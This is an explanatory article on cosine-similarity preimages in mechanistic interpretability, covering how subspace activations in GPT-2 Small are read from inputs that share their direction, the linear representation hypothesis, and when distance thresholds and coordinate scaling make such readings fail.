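# Cosine-similarity preimages: reading meaning from directions in a representation subspace, and when the reading fails

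## Reading a model's activations from the inputs that share them

A cosine-similarity preimage is a set of inputs whose activation vectors in one part of a neural network point in nearly the same direction. Researchers compare these inputs and take what they have in common to be what the activations encode. The method belongs to mechanistic interpretability, the study of neural networks' internal computations. *InversionView* (Huang, Panwar and colleagues, 2024) introduced preimages as a way of reading language models. *Decomposing Representation Space into Interpretable Subspaces with Unsupervised Learning* (Huang and Hahn, 2025) applied the idea to separate parts of a model's activations, using cosine similarity to measure closeness.

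### Activations, subspaces and features

A language model reads text as a sequence of tokens (words or pieces of words) and predicts the next one. At each place in the network and for each token position it computes a vector of numbers, and this vector is an activation. Most current language models are transformers, in which the central activation is the residual stream: a running vector at each token position, to which every layer adds its output. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, write the residual stream after layer ℓ as a plain sum:

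h_ℓ = h_0 + (Attn_1 + MLP_1) + … + (Attn_ℓ + MLP_ℓ)

Here h_0 is the token's initial vector, before the first layer. Attn is the combined output of a layer's attention heads, each of which moves information from the current and earlier positions into the current one. MLP is the output of a further block that transforms each position separately. After a few layers, the vector at the word "a" contains some information about the word itself and some about the text before it. In GPT-2 Small, the 2019 OpenAI model used in much of this work, the vector has 768 entries.

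Those entries are rarely informative one at a time. Barez and colleagues explain that nothing in the residual stream's arithmetic favors one axis over another, so a meaningful quantity may lie along any direction, spread over many entries. Researchers therefore look at directions or subspaces. A subspace is a lower-dimensional part of the activation space, like a plane in three-dimensional space. Projecting an activation onto a subspace keeps the part of the vector that lies in the subspace and drops the rest. The result is called the subspace activation.

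A feature is a property of the input that the network represents, such as "this text is about software licenses" or "the previous word was *under*". The linear representation hypothesis is that networks represent features as directions in activation space. Elhage and colleagues gave it its current form in *Toy Models of Superposition* (2022), using the familiar word-vector example in which subtracting "man" from "king" and adding "woman" gives a vector near "queen". They also noted that only the last step is linear. Whether a text is about licenses is a complicated function of its words, but under the hypothesis, once the network has computed the feature, it represents the result by adding a fixed direction, scaled by how strongly the feature is present.

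The linear representation hypothesis has a strong form, in which all features that a network uses are linear directions, and a weak form, in which some are. *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (Lee, Canby and colleagues, 2026) credits this distinction to a 2024 essay by Lewis Smith. Known counterexamples refute the strong form as stated, and the weak form rules out so little that Lee and colleagues doubt whether it should be called a hypothesis. *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (2026) defines the strong form more loosely, as covering "all or the vast majority" of features, so a handful of exceptions would not refute it.

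The hypothesis matters here because cosine similarity depends only on the vectors' directions, not their lengths. If direction encodes which feature is present and length encodes only how strongly, cosine similarity leaves out the less interesting information. Huang and Hahn acknowledge that their readings rely on the hypothesis and could be wrong where it is false.

### What an activation encodes

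Huang and colleagues explain preimages with a made-up example. Suppose an activation encodes only that the subject of a sentence is John. Replacing "John is on leave today" with "John has a cute dog" would then leave the activation unchanged, but a sentence with another subject would change it. Someone who sees only the activation cannot tell which John sentence produced it and can infer only what those sentences share. Elsewhere in the same network, the activation might encode being on leave, whoever the subject is. There, the preimage of the sentence about John's leave would include sentences about other people on leave, but not the one about the dog. A preimage therefore depends on both the sentence and the place in the network.

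The formal definition is

B = {x ∈ X : D(f(x), z) ≤ ε}

where X is the set of valid inputs, f is the function that takes an input to its activation at the chosen place, and z is the query activation, the one whose content is to be read. D measures the distance between two activations, and ε is the threshold, the distance at which an input stops counting. A text yields one activation per token position, so strictly an input belongs to the preimage if at least one of its positions comes within ε of the query.

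Setting ε to zero and asking for inputs that produce exactly the same activation is useless, because in standard transformer language models two different prompts almost surely end in different states. Nikolaou, Mencattini and colleagues (2025) proved this in *Language Models are Injective and Hence Invertible*. The exceptions form a set of parameter values with measure zero, which neither random initialization nor training will produce. *Recovering Input Text from Hidden States* (2026) notes that GPT-2 meets all the conditions of the proof. Nikolaou and colleagues also compared the last-token states of 100,000 prompts, about five billion pairs, in GPT-2 and several newer models. They found no pair within 0.000001, their cutoff for calling two states the same. The closest pair in Llama-3.1-8B was 0.001 apart after the first layer and 0.620 apart after the last.

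An exact preimage of a full residual-stream state would therefore hold one text, the query itself, plus whatever continuations one likes to attach, since a transformer of this kind does not look ahead. "What do these inputs share?" would get the answer "everything". (The theorem is about full states, and it leaves open whether a single head's output or a projection could coincide for two inputs. In practice, Huang and colleagues observe, that rarely happens either.)

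This result also bears on what "encodes" can mean. Nikolaou and colleagues built an algorithm that reconstructs a prompt from the states of one layer, one per token. In a test on GPT-2 Small, it recovered every token of 100 prompts, each 20 tokens long. In the strict information sense, then, the model's states encode every detail of the text, so the answer to whether they encode a given detail is always yes. A positive threshold ε instead tests how far the activation moves when that detail changes. Huang and colleagues justify using a threshold on the grounds that later parts of the network can pick up a large change far more easily than a tiny one, so a detail that barely moves the activation probably has little effect on them. This argument is sensible, but researchers must still use their judgment to choose D and ε.

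### Cosine similarity and its thresholds

The cosine similarity of two vectors u and v is their dot product divided by the product of their lengths:

cos(u, v) = (u · v) / (‖u‖ ‖v‖)

Cosine similarity is 1 when the vectors point the same way, 0 when they are perpendicular and −1 when they are opposite. Multiplying either vector by a positive number doesn't change it, so (3, 4) and (30, 40) have a similarity of exactly 1. To fit the definition above, one can use the cosine distance, 1 − cos(u, v). A distance of at most 0.1 is then a similarity of at least 0.9. Similarities close to 1 sound stricter than they are, so it helps to convert them into angles.

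| Lowest similarity admitted | Widest angle from the query | Share of the squared length that lies along the query, at that angle |
|---|---|---|
| 0.99 | about 8° | 98% |
| 0.9 | about 26° | 81% |
| 0.85 | about 32° | 72% |
| 0.7 | about 46° | 49% |

Huang and Hahn used a cutoff of 0.85 in most cases, lowering it to 0.7 for some queries with too few matches and raising it to as much as 0.99 where they wanted a sharper reading. Huang and colleagues used 0.9 for attention heads in GPT-2 Small. At 0.7, slightly more than half of a match's squared length can be perpendicular to the query's direction.

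An angle of 32°, which is a cosine similarity of about 0.85, is a much stricter criterion in many dimensions than in two, because random directions in a high-dimensional space are nearly always close to perpendicular. In 32 dimensions, the size of the smallest subspaces that Huang and Hahn worked with, two random directions reach a similarity of 0.85 less than once in a billion pairs. They reach 0.7 about three times in a million, so a search through a million random vectors would return a few matches by luck. In 128 dimensions, even 0.7 practically never happens by chance. The same threshold is therefore stricter in a larger subspace. Real activations are not random, though, and how densely they cluster around the query matters at least as much as these odds.

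### The procedure, step by step

To read one subspace of a residual stream, Huang and Hahn proceed as follows.

1. Take the query activation h and multiply it by an orthogonal matrix R, that is, a square matrix with RᵀR = I. This rotates (and perhaps reflects) the space without changing any length or angle.
2. Cut the rotated vector into consecutive blocks. Each block is a subspace activation, and the subspaces are perpendicular to one another. After GPT-2 Small's fifth layer there are eleven blocks, the largest with 128 entries and the smallest with 32.
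3. Do the same to a large store of other activations, the activation database. Theirs came from 2,000 sequences of general text and 2,000 artificial prompts for two tasks that researchers had already analyzed in GPT-2 Small. This made 1,178,970 activations at each of four layers, every one with a link to its source text and token position. Each block of each layer gets its own search index.
4. Pick one block and search its index for activations whose cosine similarity with the query's block is above the threshold.
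5. Display the texts behind the matches, with the matched token highlighted, and name what they share.
6. Repeat with other queries in the same block, to see whether the shared property is always of the same kind.

The last step turns readings of single activations into a reading of the subspace. If one query's matches are all the word "a" and another's are all "under", the subspace appears to encode the current token, whatever it is. Huang and Hahn compare such a subspace to a variable in a computer program, which can take many values but only one at a time. They found such subspaces in GPT-2 Small for the current token, the previous token, the position in the text and the topic.

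The matrix R is learned by neighbor distance minimization (NDM), an unsupervised method, so no one specifies which properties to look for. Training adjusts R to minimize the average distance, within each block, from an activation to its nearest neighbor. At intervals the algorithm estimates how much information pairs of blocks share and merges those that share too much. Huang and Hahn trained with Euclidean distance because cosine similarity gave similar or worse results. The length of activations therefore affects how R divides the space into blocks, although the cosine similarity used to read those blocks ignores length.

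Huang and Hahn give two reasons for splitting the vector into blocks. The first is that matches in the full space are scarce. If the state encodes both the current token and its position, a match has to agree on both, and few texts in any collection will have the same word at the same place. Those that do may just repeat the same recent words, so little can be learned from them. The second reason is that blocks with large norms dominate the similarity. Suppose one block has norm 10 and another has norm 1, and two activations agree perfectly in the first and are exactly opposite in the second. Their joint similarity is (100 − 1) / 101, or about 0.98. They count as a match under all the thresholds above except the strictest, even though some attention heads may depend on the small block, where they disagree.

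In the original method, Huang and colleagues trained a second network, a decoder, to generate inputs likely to have produced a given activation, instead of searching a database. They then ran these inputs through the first network and measured the actual distances. A decoder can generate texts that no collection contains, but it has to be trained and its coverage checked. Searching stored activations is simpler, but a preimage can then contain only inputs that are in the store. If every sentence about John in the store also mentions a dog, the reader will conclude that the activation encodes dogs, even if it doesn't.

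A preimage shows which inputs a subspace groups together, but not whether the rest of the network uses that distinction. Huang and Hahn test this with subspace patching. They run the model on one input, replace a single block of its rotated activation with the same block from another input, rotate back with Rᵀ, and run the remaining layers. If the output changes as expected, the block carried information that later layers use.

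### Other ways of reading an activation

The most common alternative is the probe, a classifier trained on labeled examples to predict a chosen property from activations. It can find only properties that somebody thought to label. Projection to the vocabulary, or the logit lens, multiplies an activation by the model's output matrix and lists the tokens that score highest. It can describe an activation only in single tokens, and Huang and colleagues argue that it can miss information that a later component uses, rather than the output. A sparse autoencoder is a second network that learns a large dictionary of directions and rebuilds each activation as a sum of a few of them.

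Sparse autoencoders are the most similar method and the main alternative. *From Directions to Regions* (2026) describes them as the predominant unsupervised method for decomposing language-model activations. The last step is much the same, since researchers usually name a dictionary direction by reading the inputs that activate it most. The two methods differ in how they organize related results. A dictionary may contain one direction for "the previous word is John" and another for "the previous word is Mary" with nothing to mark them as two values of one variable, whereas in a well-separated subspace both would appear in the same block.

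Huang and Hahn compare the method to a sparse autoencoder trained inside a single subspace and allowed only one active feature at a time. They expect its features would settle at the centers of the clusters in that subspace, and inspecting a feature would mean finding the inputs whose activations lie close to it. A preimage search does roughly this with the query activation in place of the learned feature, so they call the method, conceptually, a "parameter-free" version of such an autoencoder. The label fits only the search, because R has to be trained first and someone has to choose the threshold. Unlike the autoencoder's features, a preimage is centered on whichever activation the researcher chose, which may lie at the edge of a cluster or between two.

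## When a shared direction implies shared content

Huang and Hahn concede that the linear representation hypothesis "could be untrue in some cases". *The Linear Representation Hypothesis Needs a Group Action* (Yao, Li and Liu, 2026) argues that the hypothesis is a family of claims that differ on what kind of mathematical object a feature is. Preimages rely on the additive version, in which an activation h is a sum of feature directions, each multiplied by the strength of its feature.

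h = x₁v₁ + x₂v₂ + … = Σ xᵢvᵢ

Here vᵢ is the direction of feature i, a unit vector that is the same for every input. The number xᵢ is positive if the input has the feature and zero otherwise. Some versions add a constant vector to the sum, which affects cosines.

### One active feature, or several

Suppose that only one feature is ever active in a subspace at a time. The query activation is x₁v₁, and another input with the same feature, perhaps a much weaker instance of it, gives y₁v₁. Their cosine similarity is

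cos(x₁v₁, y₁v₁) = x₁y₁ / (x₁y₁) = 1

Feature strengths cancel in cosine similarity, so an input with some other feature v₂ has similarity v₁ · v₂. If the threshold is above v₁ · v₂ for every other feature in the subspace, the preimage is exactly the set of inputs that have the first feature. Any threshold between the largest v₁ · v₂ and 1 gives the same set. If a preimage changes a lot between 0.8 and 0.9, the subspace probably holds more than one feature at a time.

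Now let a second feature be active too, in a direction perpendicular to the first. The query is still v₁ alone, but the other input gives x₁v₁ + x₂v₂. With r = x₂/x₁ for the relative strength of the second component, the similarity is

cos = x₁ / √(x₁² + x₂²) = 1 / √(1 + r²)

An input passes a cosine-similarity threshold t if r, the strength of its second component relative to the first, is at most √(1/t² − 1). At t = 0.85 the limit is 0.62, so the threshold does not detect a second component up to 0.62 times as strong as the first. The limit is 0.14 at t = 0.99 and 1.02 at t = 0.7.

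A reader who finds that all the matches have the first feature may miss that the subspace also encodes the second. The preimage also excludes inputs that have the first feature if their second feature is stronger than the limit. The limit applies to the total perpendicular length, so ten extra features, each at 0.19 times the strength of the first, would pass as easily as one at 0.6. The matches also don't have to resemble one another. Two inputs on opposite sides of the query that each just pass 0.85 have a similarity of only about 0.44 to each other.

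The query itself may also contain two features. If they are equally strong and perpendicular, an input with only one of them has a similarity of 0.71 to the query, so it passes a threshold of 0.7 but not one of 0.85. Huang and Hahn found what looks like a case of this in GPT-2 Small. They queried a subspace that normally encodes the previous token, at the word "under" in the phrase "copyrighted work under". Too few activations reached a similarity of 0.85, so they lowered the threshold to 0.7. Some of the new matches had "work" among the preceding tokens and others had "COPYRIGHT", so someone looking for one property shared by all these matches would not have found it. Huang and Hahn attribute this to the subspace encoding both words, which kept inputs with just one from getting a high similarity. The arithmetic fits this explanation well, although nobody measured how strong the two components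 were.

Feature directions that are not perpendicular cause more serious trouble. Huang and Hahn draw five features in a plane, which has room for only two perpendicular directions. If the five are evenly spaced, they lie 72° apart. When the two neighbors of any feature are equally active, their sum points exactly along the feature between them, with a cosine similarity of 1. No similarity threshold can separate this input from one that activates only the middle feature, though the two inputs have no feature in common.

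### Features that exclude one another

Later layers have the same problem as the reader if they have to recover which features are active from a vector in that plane, because two active neighbors will look like the feature between them. Training should therefore discourage the network from packing features closely when they often occur together, though it can still do so when they never occur together.

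Huang and Hahn argue that a subspace might hold one feature at a time because some features are mutually exclusive, meaning that at most one of them is active for any input. For example, the previous token can be "the" or "under" but not both, and the sum of two digits can be 5 or 6. A group of such features makes up the possible values of one variable. An activation contains at most one feature from each group, while the groups vary independently. Directions within a group can overlap because its features are never active together and so can't be confused. Features from different groups do occur together, which pushes their directions toward being perpendicular. In the ideal case, every group gets its own subspace, perpendicular to all the others.

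A network can represent more features than it has dimensions by giving them overlapping directions, which is called superposition. Elhage and colleagues found in 2022 that superposition required sparsity, meaning that each feature is rarely active. Huang and Hahn think that mutual exclusiveness may be more fundamental. Sparsity makes it unlikely that two features are active together, but it doesn't distinguish between pairs, and in language some pairs are active together far more often than others.

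They tested the idea with Elhage and colleagues' toy model, a tiny network that compresses a list of feature values x into a shorter vector h and then tries to recover the list:

h = Wx,  x′ = ReLU(Wᵀh + b)

ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero. Each column of the matrix W is the direction of one feature. The 40 features were split into two groups of 20, and h had 12 dimensions. In each training example, each group was inactive with probability 0.25. Otherwise, one randomly chosen feature in the group took a random value between 0 and 1.

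After training, directions from the same group overlapped and were perpendicular to directions from other groups. Each group occupied five dimensions. The reconstructions left about 6% of the variance unexplained, so the network lost little by representing 20 features in five dimensions. When Huang and Hahn applied NDM to the activations, it divided the space into two six-dimensional blocks that matched the groups almost perfectly.

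Two variations help show why this happens. When each group was silent 75% of the time, the two groups were active together in only one example in sixteen, compared with nine in sixteen before. Their directions were then no longer quite perpendicular, as the argument predicts, because there was less to gain from keeping the groups apart. Another variation had four groups, two with 5 features and two with 15. With only 10 dimensions, the network didn't have room to keep all four apart, so it made the two larger groups overlap. Each feature in those groups occurred less often, so mixing them up caused less error. With 16 dimensions, there was enough room for even some features within the same group to be perpendicular. Whether subspaces are perpendicular therefore depends on how often features occur together and how much room there is, and neither is known for a real language model.

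The toy model shows that a network trained on data with exclusive groups will tend to separate them, but it can't show that language has such groups, because the experimenters put them into the data. Huang and Hahn believe that exclusive groups are pervasive, and examples like the previous token are convincing, but many properties are not exclusive. A text can be about both medicine and law, for example. Huang and Hahn also justify NDM without assuming exclusive groups. Short distances between neighbors are associated with low entropy inside each block, and therefore with less shared information between blocks. That is a good reason to treat the blocks as separate units, but it doesn't guarantee that only one feature at a time is active inside a block, which the cosine reading also requires.

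### Why one subspace at a time

If an activation contains one feature from each of ten or so groups, then the full vector has many active features even in the ideal case, and the two-feature calculation applies to it with full force. The earlier example, in which a long block hid a reversal in a short one, follows from a general formula. Let two activations both have length a in subspace A and length b in subspace B, and let their similarities within the two subspaces be cos_A and cos_B. Their joint similarity is a weighted average:

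cos = (a² · cos_A + b² · cos_B) / (a² + b²)

The joint similarity is the average of the similarities in the two subspaces, weighted by squared length. If both activations have length 10 in the large subspace and 2 in the small one, with similarities of 0.95 and −1, the joint similarity is (95 − 4)/104, or 0.875, which still passes a threshold of 0.85. Even if the activations agreed perfectly in the large subspace, a complete reversal in the small one would push the joint similarity below 0.85 only if their length there were more than 0.28 times their length in the large one. If their contents in the small subspace were unrelated, with a similarity of 0, that ratio would have to exceed 0.42.

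Small subspaces can strongly affect a model's output. Huang and Hahn gave GPT-2 Small sentences such as "The war lasted from the year 1732 to the year 17", which it should complete with a year after 1732. NDM had divided the residual stream after the tenth layer into 13 blocks, and they patched one block at a time from a sentence whose starting year ended in 01. Patching one 64-dimensional block lowered the total probability of valid years by about 30 percentage points, while no other block had an effect of more than about 5 points. That block held only about 4% of the variance in the activations. Two other blocks together held about 40% and had effects of around one point each.

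Variance leaves out any length that is the same for all inputs, so these percentages are only a rough guide to the weights in the cosine. Still, a search in the full space would mostly return inputs that agree in the blocks with the most length. Those inputs might have different starting years, and the reader could conclude that the activation contains no information about the year.

Splitting the vector only partly solves the problem. The same formula holds inside a block, so if NDM leaves two variables in one block, the one with the greater length dominates the preimages there.

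### Rotation, rescaling and the origin

Cosine similarity depends on the coordinates used to measure it. Rotating the space, as NDM's matrix R does, or scaling every coordinate equally leaves it unchanged, but scaling coordinates by different amounts can change it. For example, the vectors (1, 1) and (1, −1) are perpendicular, so their similarity is 0. Multiplying the first coordinate of each by 4 gives (4, 1) and (4, −1), whose similarity is 15/17, or about 0.88, which is high enough to count as a match at a threshold of 0.85.

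Shifting the origin changes cosines too. The vectors (10, 1) and (10, −1) have a similarity of 0.98. If all the activations in a subspace contain the same constant part (10, 0), then subtracting it leaves (0, 1) and (0, −1), with a similarity of −1. The high similarity came entirely from the constant part, which doesn't distinguish between inputs. Yao and colleagues note that if the activations are first centered by subtracting their mean, such shifts don't affect the cosine. The search Huang and Hahn describe has no centering step.

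The additive model still holds after an uneven stretch or a shift. The stretch changes the feature directions, but the activation is still a sum of them with the same strengths. The shift changes only the constant vector. Yao and colleagues make the more general point that none of the usual versions of the linear representation hypothesis requires angles, although much of the evidence for them does. The hypothesis could therefore be true of a model even if cosine similarities in that model mean very little.

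Reading blocks separately partly protects against this. If training made one whole block five times longer, the joint similarity would change, but similarities within that block would stay the same. In the example with lengths of 10 and 2, making the small block five times longer lowers the joint similarity from 0.875 to slightly below zero. Uneven stretching inside a block is still a risk.

### What training fixes

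Uneven stretching is a danger if training does not fix the scale of each coordinate. Steck, Ekanadham and Kallus (2024), in *Is Cosine-Similarity of Embeddings Really About Similarity?*, showed that in some models it does not. They studied a simple recommender system that learns a vector for each user and each item and predicts the user's interest in the item from the dot product. Doubling the first coordinate of every user vector and halving the first coordinate of every item vector leaves all the predictions unchanged. In one of the two training objectives they analyzed, the penalty for complexity also stays the same, so training does not determine the scaling, even though the scaling affects the cosines between items.

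In the extreme case, where the vectors have as many dimensions as there are items, a suitable rescaling makes every item perpendicular to every other, so each item is similar only to itself, yet the model's predictions don't change. Steck and colleagues also simulated 20,000 users and 1,000 items in five clusters, and found that different reasonable scalings gave very different similarities between items. Under the second objective, which penalizes the size of the user vectors and the item vectors separately, the solution is unique apart from rotations. Steck and colleagues say it is an open question whether the cosines from this solution are the best measure of similarity.

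The proofs cover only linear models. Steck and colleagues expected similar or larger problems in deep networks, where different layers may have different penalties, but they did not test any.

Bouhsine (2026), in *In Defense of Cosine Similarity*, accepts the mathematics but attributes the problem to training. If a model has to keep its vectors at length 1 while it learns, as many models built for comparing sentences or images do, uneven rescaling would generally break that rule, so the ambiguity disappears. His proof of this has a gap, because some vectors keep length 1 under uneven rescaling. For example, multiplying the first coordinate by √1.5 and the second by √0.5 leaves (1, 1)/√2 and (1, −1)/√2 at length 1 but changes their similarity from 0 to 0.5. Such cases need specially arranged vectors, though, and will rarely occur with many varied items. More important for preimages, Bouhsine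 concedes that normalizing vectors after training does not help, because the accidental scaling is already in them. Cosine preimages in GPT-2 rely on normalizing after training, and nobody trained its residual stream for comparison by cosine.

For language models, the standard treatment is that of Park, Choe and Veitch (2023), in *The Linear Representation Hypothesis and the Geometry of Large Language Models*. At the end of its computation, a language model has a vector λ(x) for the text so far and a vector γ(y) for every possible next token y, called the token's unembedding. The probability of each token depends on the dot product:

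P(y | x) ∝ exp(λ(x)ᵀγ(y))

For any invertible matrix A, replacing every γ(y) with Aγ(y) and every λ(x) with A⁻ᵀλ(x) leaves the dot products unchanged. The probabilities are therefore unchanged too, and the training objective depends only on them. Since A can stretch the space arbitrarily unevenly, Park and colleagues conclude that there is no obvious reason to expect ordinary angles between these vectors to reflect meaning.

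Their remedy is to choose the measure of angle by what it should achieve. Two concepts are "causally separable" if they can vary freely of each other, as language and gender do in "king", "queen", "roi" and "reine". A "causal inner product" is a replacement for the dot product under which such concepts come out perpendicular. To estimate one, Park and colleagues assume that, for a word picked at random from the vocabulary, knowing its value on one concept reveals nothing about its value on a separable one. This leads to

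⟨u, w⟩ = uᵀ Cov(γ)⁻¹ w

where Cov(γ) is the covariance matrix of the unembedding vectors. In effect, one first rescales the space so that the vectors vary equally in all directions, which is known as whitening, and then measures angles as usual. If the first coordinate of the earlier example varied four times as widely as the second and the two were uncorrelated, whitening would turn (4, 1) and (4, −1) back into perpendicular vectors. The formula is still partly a matter of choice. The assumption narrows the options down to a family with as many free parameters as the space has dimensions, and Park and colleagues say that they have no principle for picking one member over another.

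"The Linear Representation Hypothesis and the Geometry of Large Language Models" reports experiments on LLaMA-2 with 7 billion parameters, using 27 concepts defined by pairs of words, such as male and female or singular and plural. For every concept except the relation of a thing to its part, the differences between the paired words lined up in a common direction. Most pairs of concept directions were nearly perpendicular, but those for related concepts, such as different verb endings, were not. The paper also uses the covariance matrix to turn the male-to-female direction into a vector that can be added to the model's state. When this vector was added to the state for "Long live the", "queen" replaced "king" as the most likely next word.

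Near-perpendicular directions are weak evidence on their own, because random directions in so many dimensions would look much the same. Golechha, Bushnaq and colleagues made this objection in *Intricacies of Feature Geometry in Large Language Models* (2025), mainly against *The Geometry of Categorical and Hierarchical Concepts in Large Language Models* (Park, Choe and colleagues, 2025), which had extended the framework to concepts without a natural opposite, such as whether a word names an animal. Golechha and colleagues obtained similar results from random data. Yao and colleagues point out that whitening can also produce perpendicularity by itself. The exceptions (the clusters of verb endings and of languages) and the success in changing the model's output are better evidence that the geometry has something to do with meaning, because the objection doesn't apply to them.

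Other tests of whitening have had mixed results. *Incorporating Hierarchical Semantics in Sparse Autoencoder Architectures* (2025) reports that a sparse autoencoder trained on unembedding vectors learned no coherent features unless the vectors were whitened first. *Concepts Whisper* (2026) compared ways of mapping concept vectors between languages, across 17 models and four language pairs, and found no benefit from adding whitening. *When Language Representations Interact* (2026) nevertheless uses the causal inner product for work across languages, on the grounds that correlations in the data can distort ordinary angles.

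Ordinary angles also work better than the argument from A would suggest. *On the Origins of Linear Representations in Large Language Models*, a theoretical paper from 2024, offers an explanation based on gradient descent, the procedure that searches for solutions during training. Different solutions may meet the training objective equally well, but in the model of language the paper analyzes, gradient descent favors those in which independent concepts are almost perpendicular in the ordinary sense.

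All this concerns the vectors at the very end of the network. Park and colleagues leave the activations of intermediate layers, which Huang and Hahn read, to future work. Some later papers do study these activations. *Toward a Flexible Framework for Linear Representation Hypothesis Using Maximum Likelihood Estimation* (2025) tries both ordinary and whitened geometry on them. *Towards Atoms of Large Language Models* (2025) objects that the causal inner product is tied to a fixed table of output tokens, and proposes another one for internal representations, designed to make their basic units perpendicular. Researchers have not agreed on a replacement for the ordinary cosine in intermediate layers.

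It also matters where one reads the activation. An attention head computes a "query" vector and a "key" vector for each position and uses their dot products to decide where to attend. In the basic design, these vectors have the same freedom as the users and items in the recommender system, since one can stretch all the queries and shrink all the keys without changing what the model does. A common way of encoding positions reduces this freedom but doesn't remove it. Yao and colleagues conclude that cosines between keys are not a property of the function that the model computes. Their example is KeyDiff, which saves memory by discarding keys according to their cosine similarity. It could discard different tokens in two copies of a model that behave identically.

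Cosine similarity is safer to use in the residual stream, which doesn't change when queries are stretched and keys are shrunk. In GPT-2, each attention or MLP block also begins with layer normalization, which divides the residual stream vector by a measure of its ordinary length. Stretching the stream unevenly would change this length by different amounts for different inputs, and the later weights could not in general compensate. The architecture therefore gives ordinary length a special role in the residual stream. Normalization also largely removes the length of the whole vector, which is some reason to ignore that length. The same reasoning doesn't apply to a single subspace, because its share of the total length survives normalization and can carry information.

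None of this proves that angles in the residual stream track meaning, but the test with starting years is some evidence that they do. NDM could only divide the space into blocks that are perpendicular in the ordinary sense, and one of those blocks held most of the information about the year that the model used. Yao and colleagues also accept a simpler defense, that the geometry of a trained model is a fact about that model even if other versions could have computed the same function. A preimage reading can rely on that geometry if it makes claims only about that model. A claim that language models in general represent something this way would require finding the same representation in separate training runs.

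### The assumptions

To get from "these activations point the same way" to "these inputs share this content", a reader has to assume five things.

1. **Features are directions.** Each feature has one fixed direction, and the activation is the sum of the active ones. If the values of a feature lie along a curve instead, a preimage will return a stretch of the curve, and the threshold will decide how long a stretch.
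2. **Length carries no separate content.** The length of a subspace activation reflects only how strongly a feature is present. If two different things share a direction and differ in length, the cosine merges them.
3. **One feature dominates.** Either the features in a subspace exclude one another, or everything else that is active there is weak, at most 0.62 times the main component in total for a threshold of 0.85.
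4. **The origin and the scale are meaningful.** No large constant part inflates the similarities, and no accident of training has stretched some coordinates within the subspace relative to others.
5. **The database is representative.** It contains inputs that have the feature but differ in other respects. The artificial prompts in Huang and Hahn's database come from templates, so the matches for a query from one of them may share little more than the template. A different collection of texts might also suggest a different meaning for the same direction.

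## How distance and threshold shaped readings in two small transformers

Reading an activation from its preimage requires choosing a distance D and a threshold ε. In two of their 2024 experiments, Huang and colleagues used cosine distance for GPT-2 Small and a form of Euclidean distance for a much smaller transformer they had trained to add three-digit numbers. They set the threshold to 0.1 in both experiments, but the two thresholds are not equally strict.

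### How the decoder works

Finding a complete preimage would require running every possible input through the model, and the number of inputs grows exponentially with their length. Huang and colleagues instead trained a decoder to generate likely members of the preimage. They ran many inputs through the model under study and stored activations from different places in the network and positions in the input, along with the texts that produced them. The decoder received an activation and a label for its place in the network, and learned to write out the text that produced it. For GPT-2 Small and the addition model, the decoder was a two-layer transformer with six extra layers for processing the activation. They trained it on 20 million examples for GPT-2 Small and 100 million for the addition model.

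This training rewards the decoder for recovering the original text exactly, but a preimage should also contain other texts that produce a similar activation. To get more varied texts, Huang and colleagues raised the temperature, which gives unlikely tokens a better chance of being chosen, and added noise to the activation before the decoder received it.

The decoder often generates inputs outside the preimage. In the final checks during training, the share that fell inside averaged 58.0% for GPT-2 Small and 88.6% for the addition model. Huang and colleagues therefore ran every generated input through the original model and counted it as part of the preimage only if its activation there was within the threshold.

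Some newer methods have no such check. They pass an activation to a second language model, which describes it in words. In *Do Activation Verbalization Methods Convey Privileged Information?*, Li, Ceballos Arroyo and colleagues (2026) compared two of these methods with a baseline that received the input text but no activation, using questions about facts such as a country's currency. With Llama 3.1 8B, the baseline and the better method each answered 64% correctly, and the other method answered 38% correctly. In further experiments, the descriptions often reflected the second model's knowledge, whether or not the first model had it. Huang and colleagues' decoder also writes false sentences and wrong sums, but this does no harm, because the texts are judged only by the activations they produce in the original model.

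The check can't reveal inputs that the decoder never generates, and these missing inputs can mislead a reader just as gaps in a database can.

### Reading attention heads in GPT-2 Small

The GPT-2 Small experiment used indirect object identification, a task in which the model should complete a sentence such as "When Mary and John went to the store ..." with "Mary". In 2022, Wang and colleagues traced this ability to 26 attention heads, using experiments designed for the task. Huang and colleagues trained their decoder on 250,000 sentences of this type and read the outputs of the same heads, using cosine distance with a threshold of ε = 0.1, which is a similarity of at least 0.9.

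For head 9.9 (the tenth head in the tenth layer, since numbering starts at zero), the query came from the word "to" in a sentence where Justin was the recipient, and Justin was the recipient in every sentence in the preimage. This agrees with Wang and colleagues' finding that the head copies the recipient's name. When Huang and colleagues allowed matches at any position, some were at the word "gave", where the recipient's name is also a likely next word.

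In the preimage of head 7.3, the names varied freely, but the giver was always the first of the two people mentioned, as in the query. The head's output therefore contains the order of the names but not the names themselves. To separate these two kinds of information, Wang and colleagues had needed several sets of sentences in which they removed or reversed one or the other.

The readings differed from the earlier account for only three of the 26 heads. Wang and colleagues had observed that heads 0.1 and 0.10 attend to the earlier occurrence of a repeated name, and had supposed that they copy its position. The preimages indicated that they copy the name itself. No earlier measurement contradicted this, because Wang and colleagues had tested only where these heads attend. For the third, head 5.9, the preimage showed almost no information, possibly because the decoder had been trained only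 on sentences of this type.

Agreement on 23 heads is good evidence that the method works, although the earlier results were already public, so the readers could have known what to look for.

### Why Euclidean distance needed a larger threshold

Huang and colleagues also tried normalized Euclidean distance on these heads. For a query activation z and another activation a, it is

D(a, z) = ‖a − z‖ / ‖z‖

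With ε = 0.1, many preimages were tiny or empty. The readings matched the earlier ones only when the threshold was raised to about 0.4. An example for head 7.3 shows why this value works. Apart from the query itself, the closest listed sentence is at a distance of 0.186. The giver comes first in every listed sentence up to 0.331 and second in the next one, at 0.476, so a threshold of 0.4 falls between them.

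Huang and colleagues attribute the larger threshold to the number of dimensions. Activations in GPT-2 Small have 768 entries, compared with 32 in the addition model and 64 in another small model they had trained to count characters. With more dimensions, the region within a fixed distance of the query is a smaller share of the whole space, so fewer inputs fall inside it. Cosine distance includes more inputs because it ignores differences in vector length.

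Most of the difference, however, follows from the definitions of the two distances, whatever the number of dimensions. Let c be the cosine similarity of a and z, and let s be the length of a divided by the length of z. Then

D² = 1 + s² − 2sc

If the two activations are equally long, s is 1 and D = √(2(1 − c)). A cosine distance of 0.1 (c = 0.9) equals a normalized Euclidean distance of 0.45, close to the 0.4 that worked. A normalized Euclidean distance of 0.1 equals a cosine distance of only 0.005 (c = 0.995), so a threshold of 0.1 is about twenty times stricter when applied to Euclidean distance than to cosine distance.

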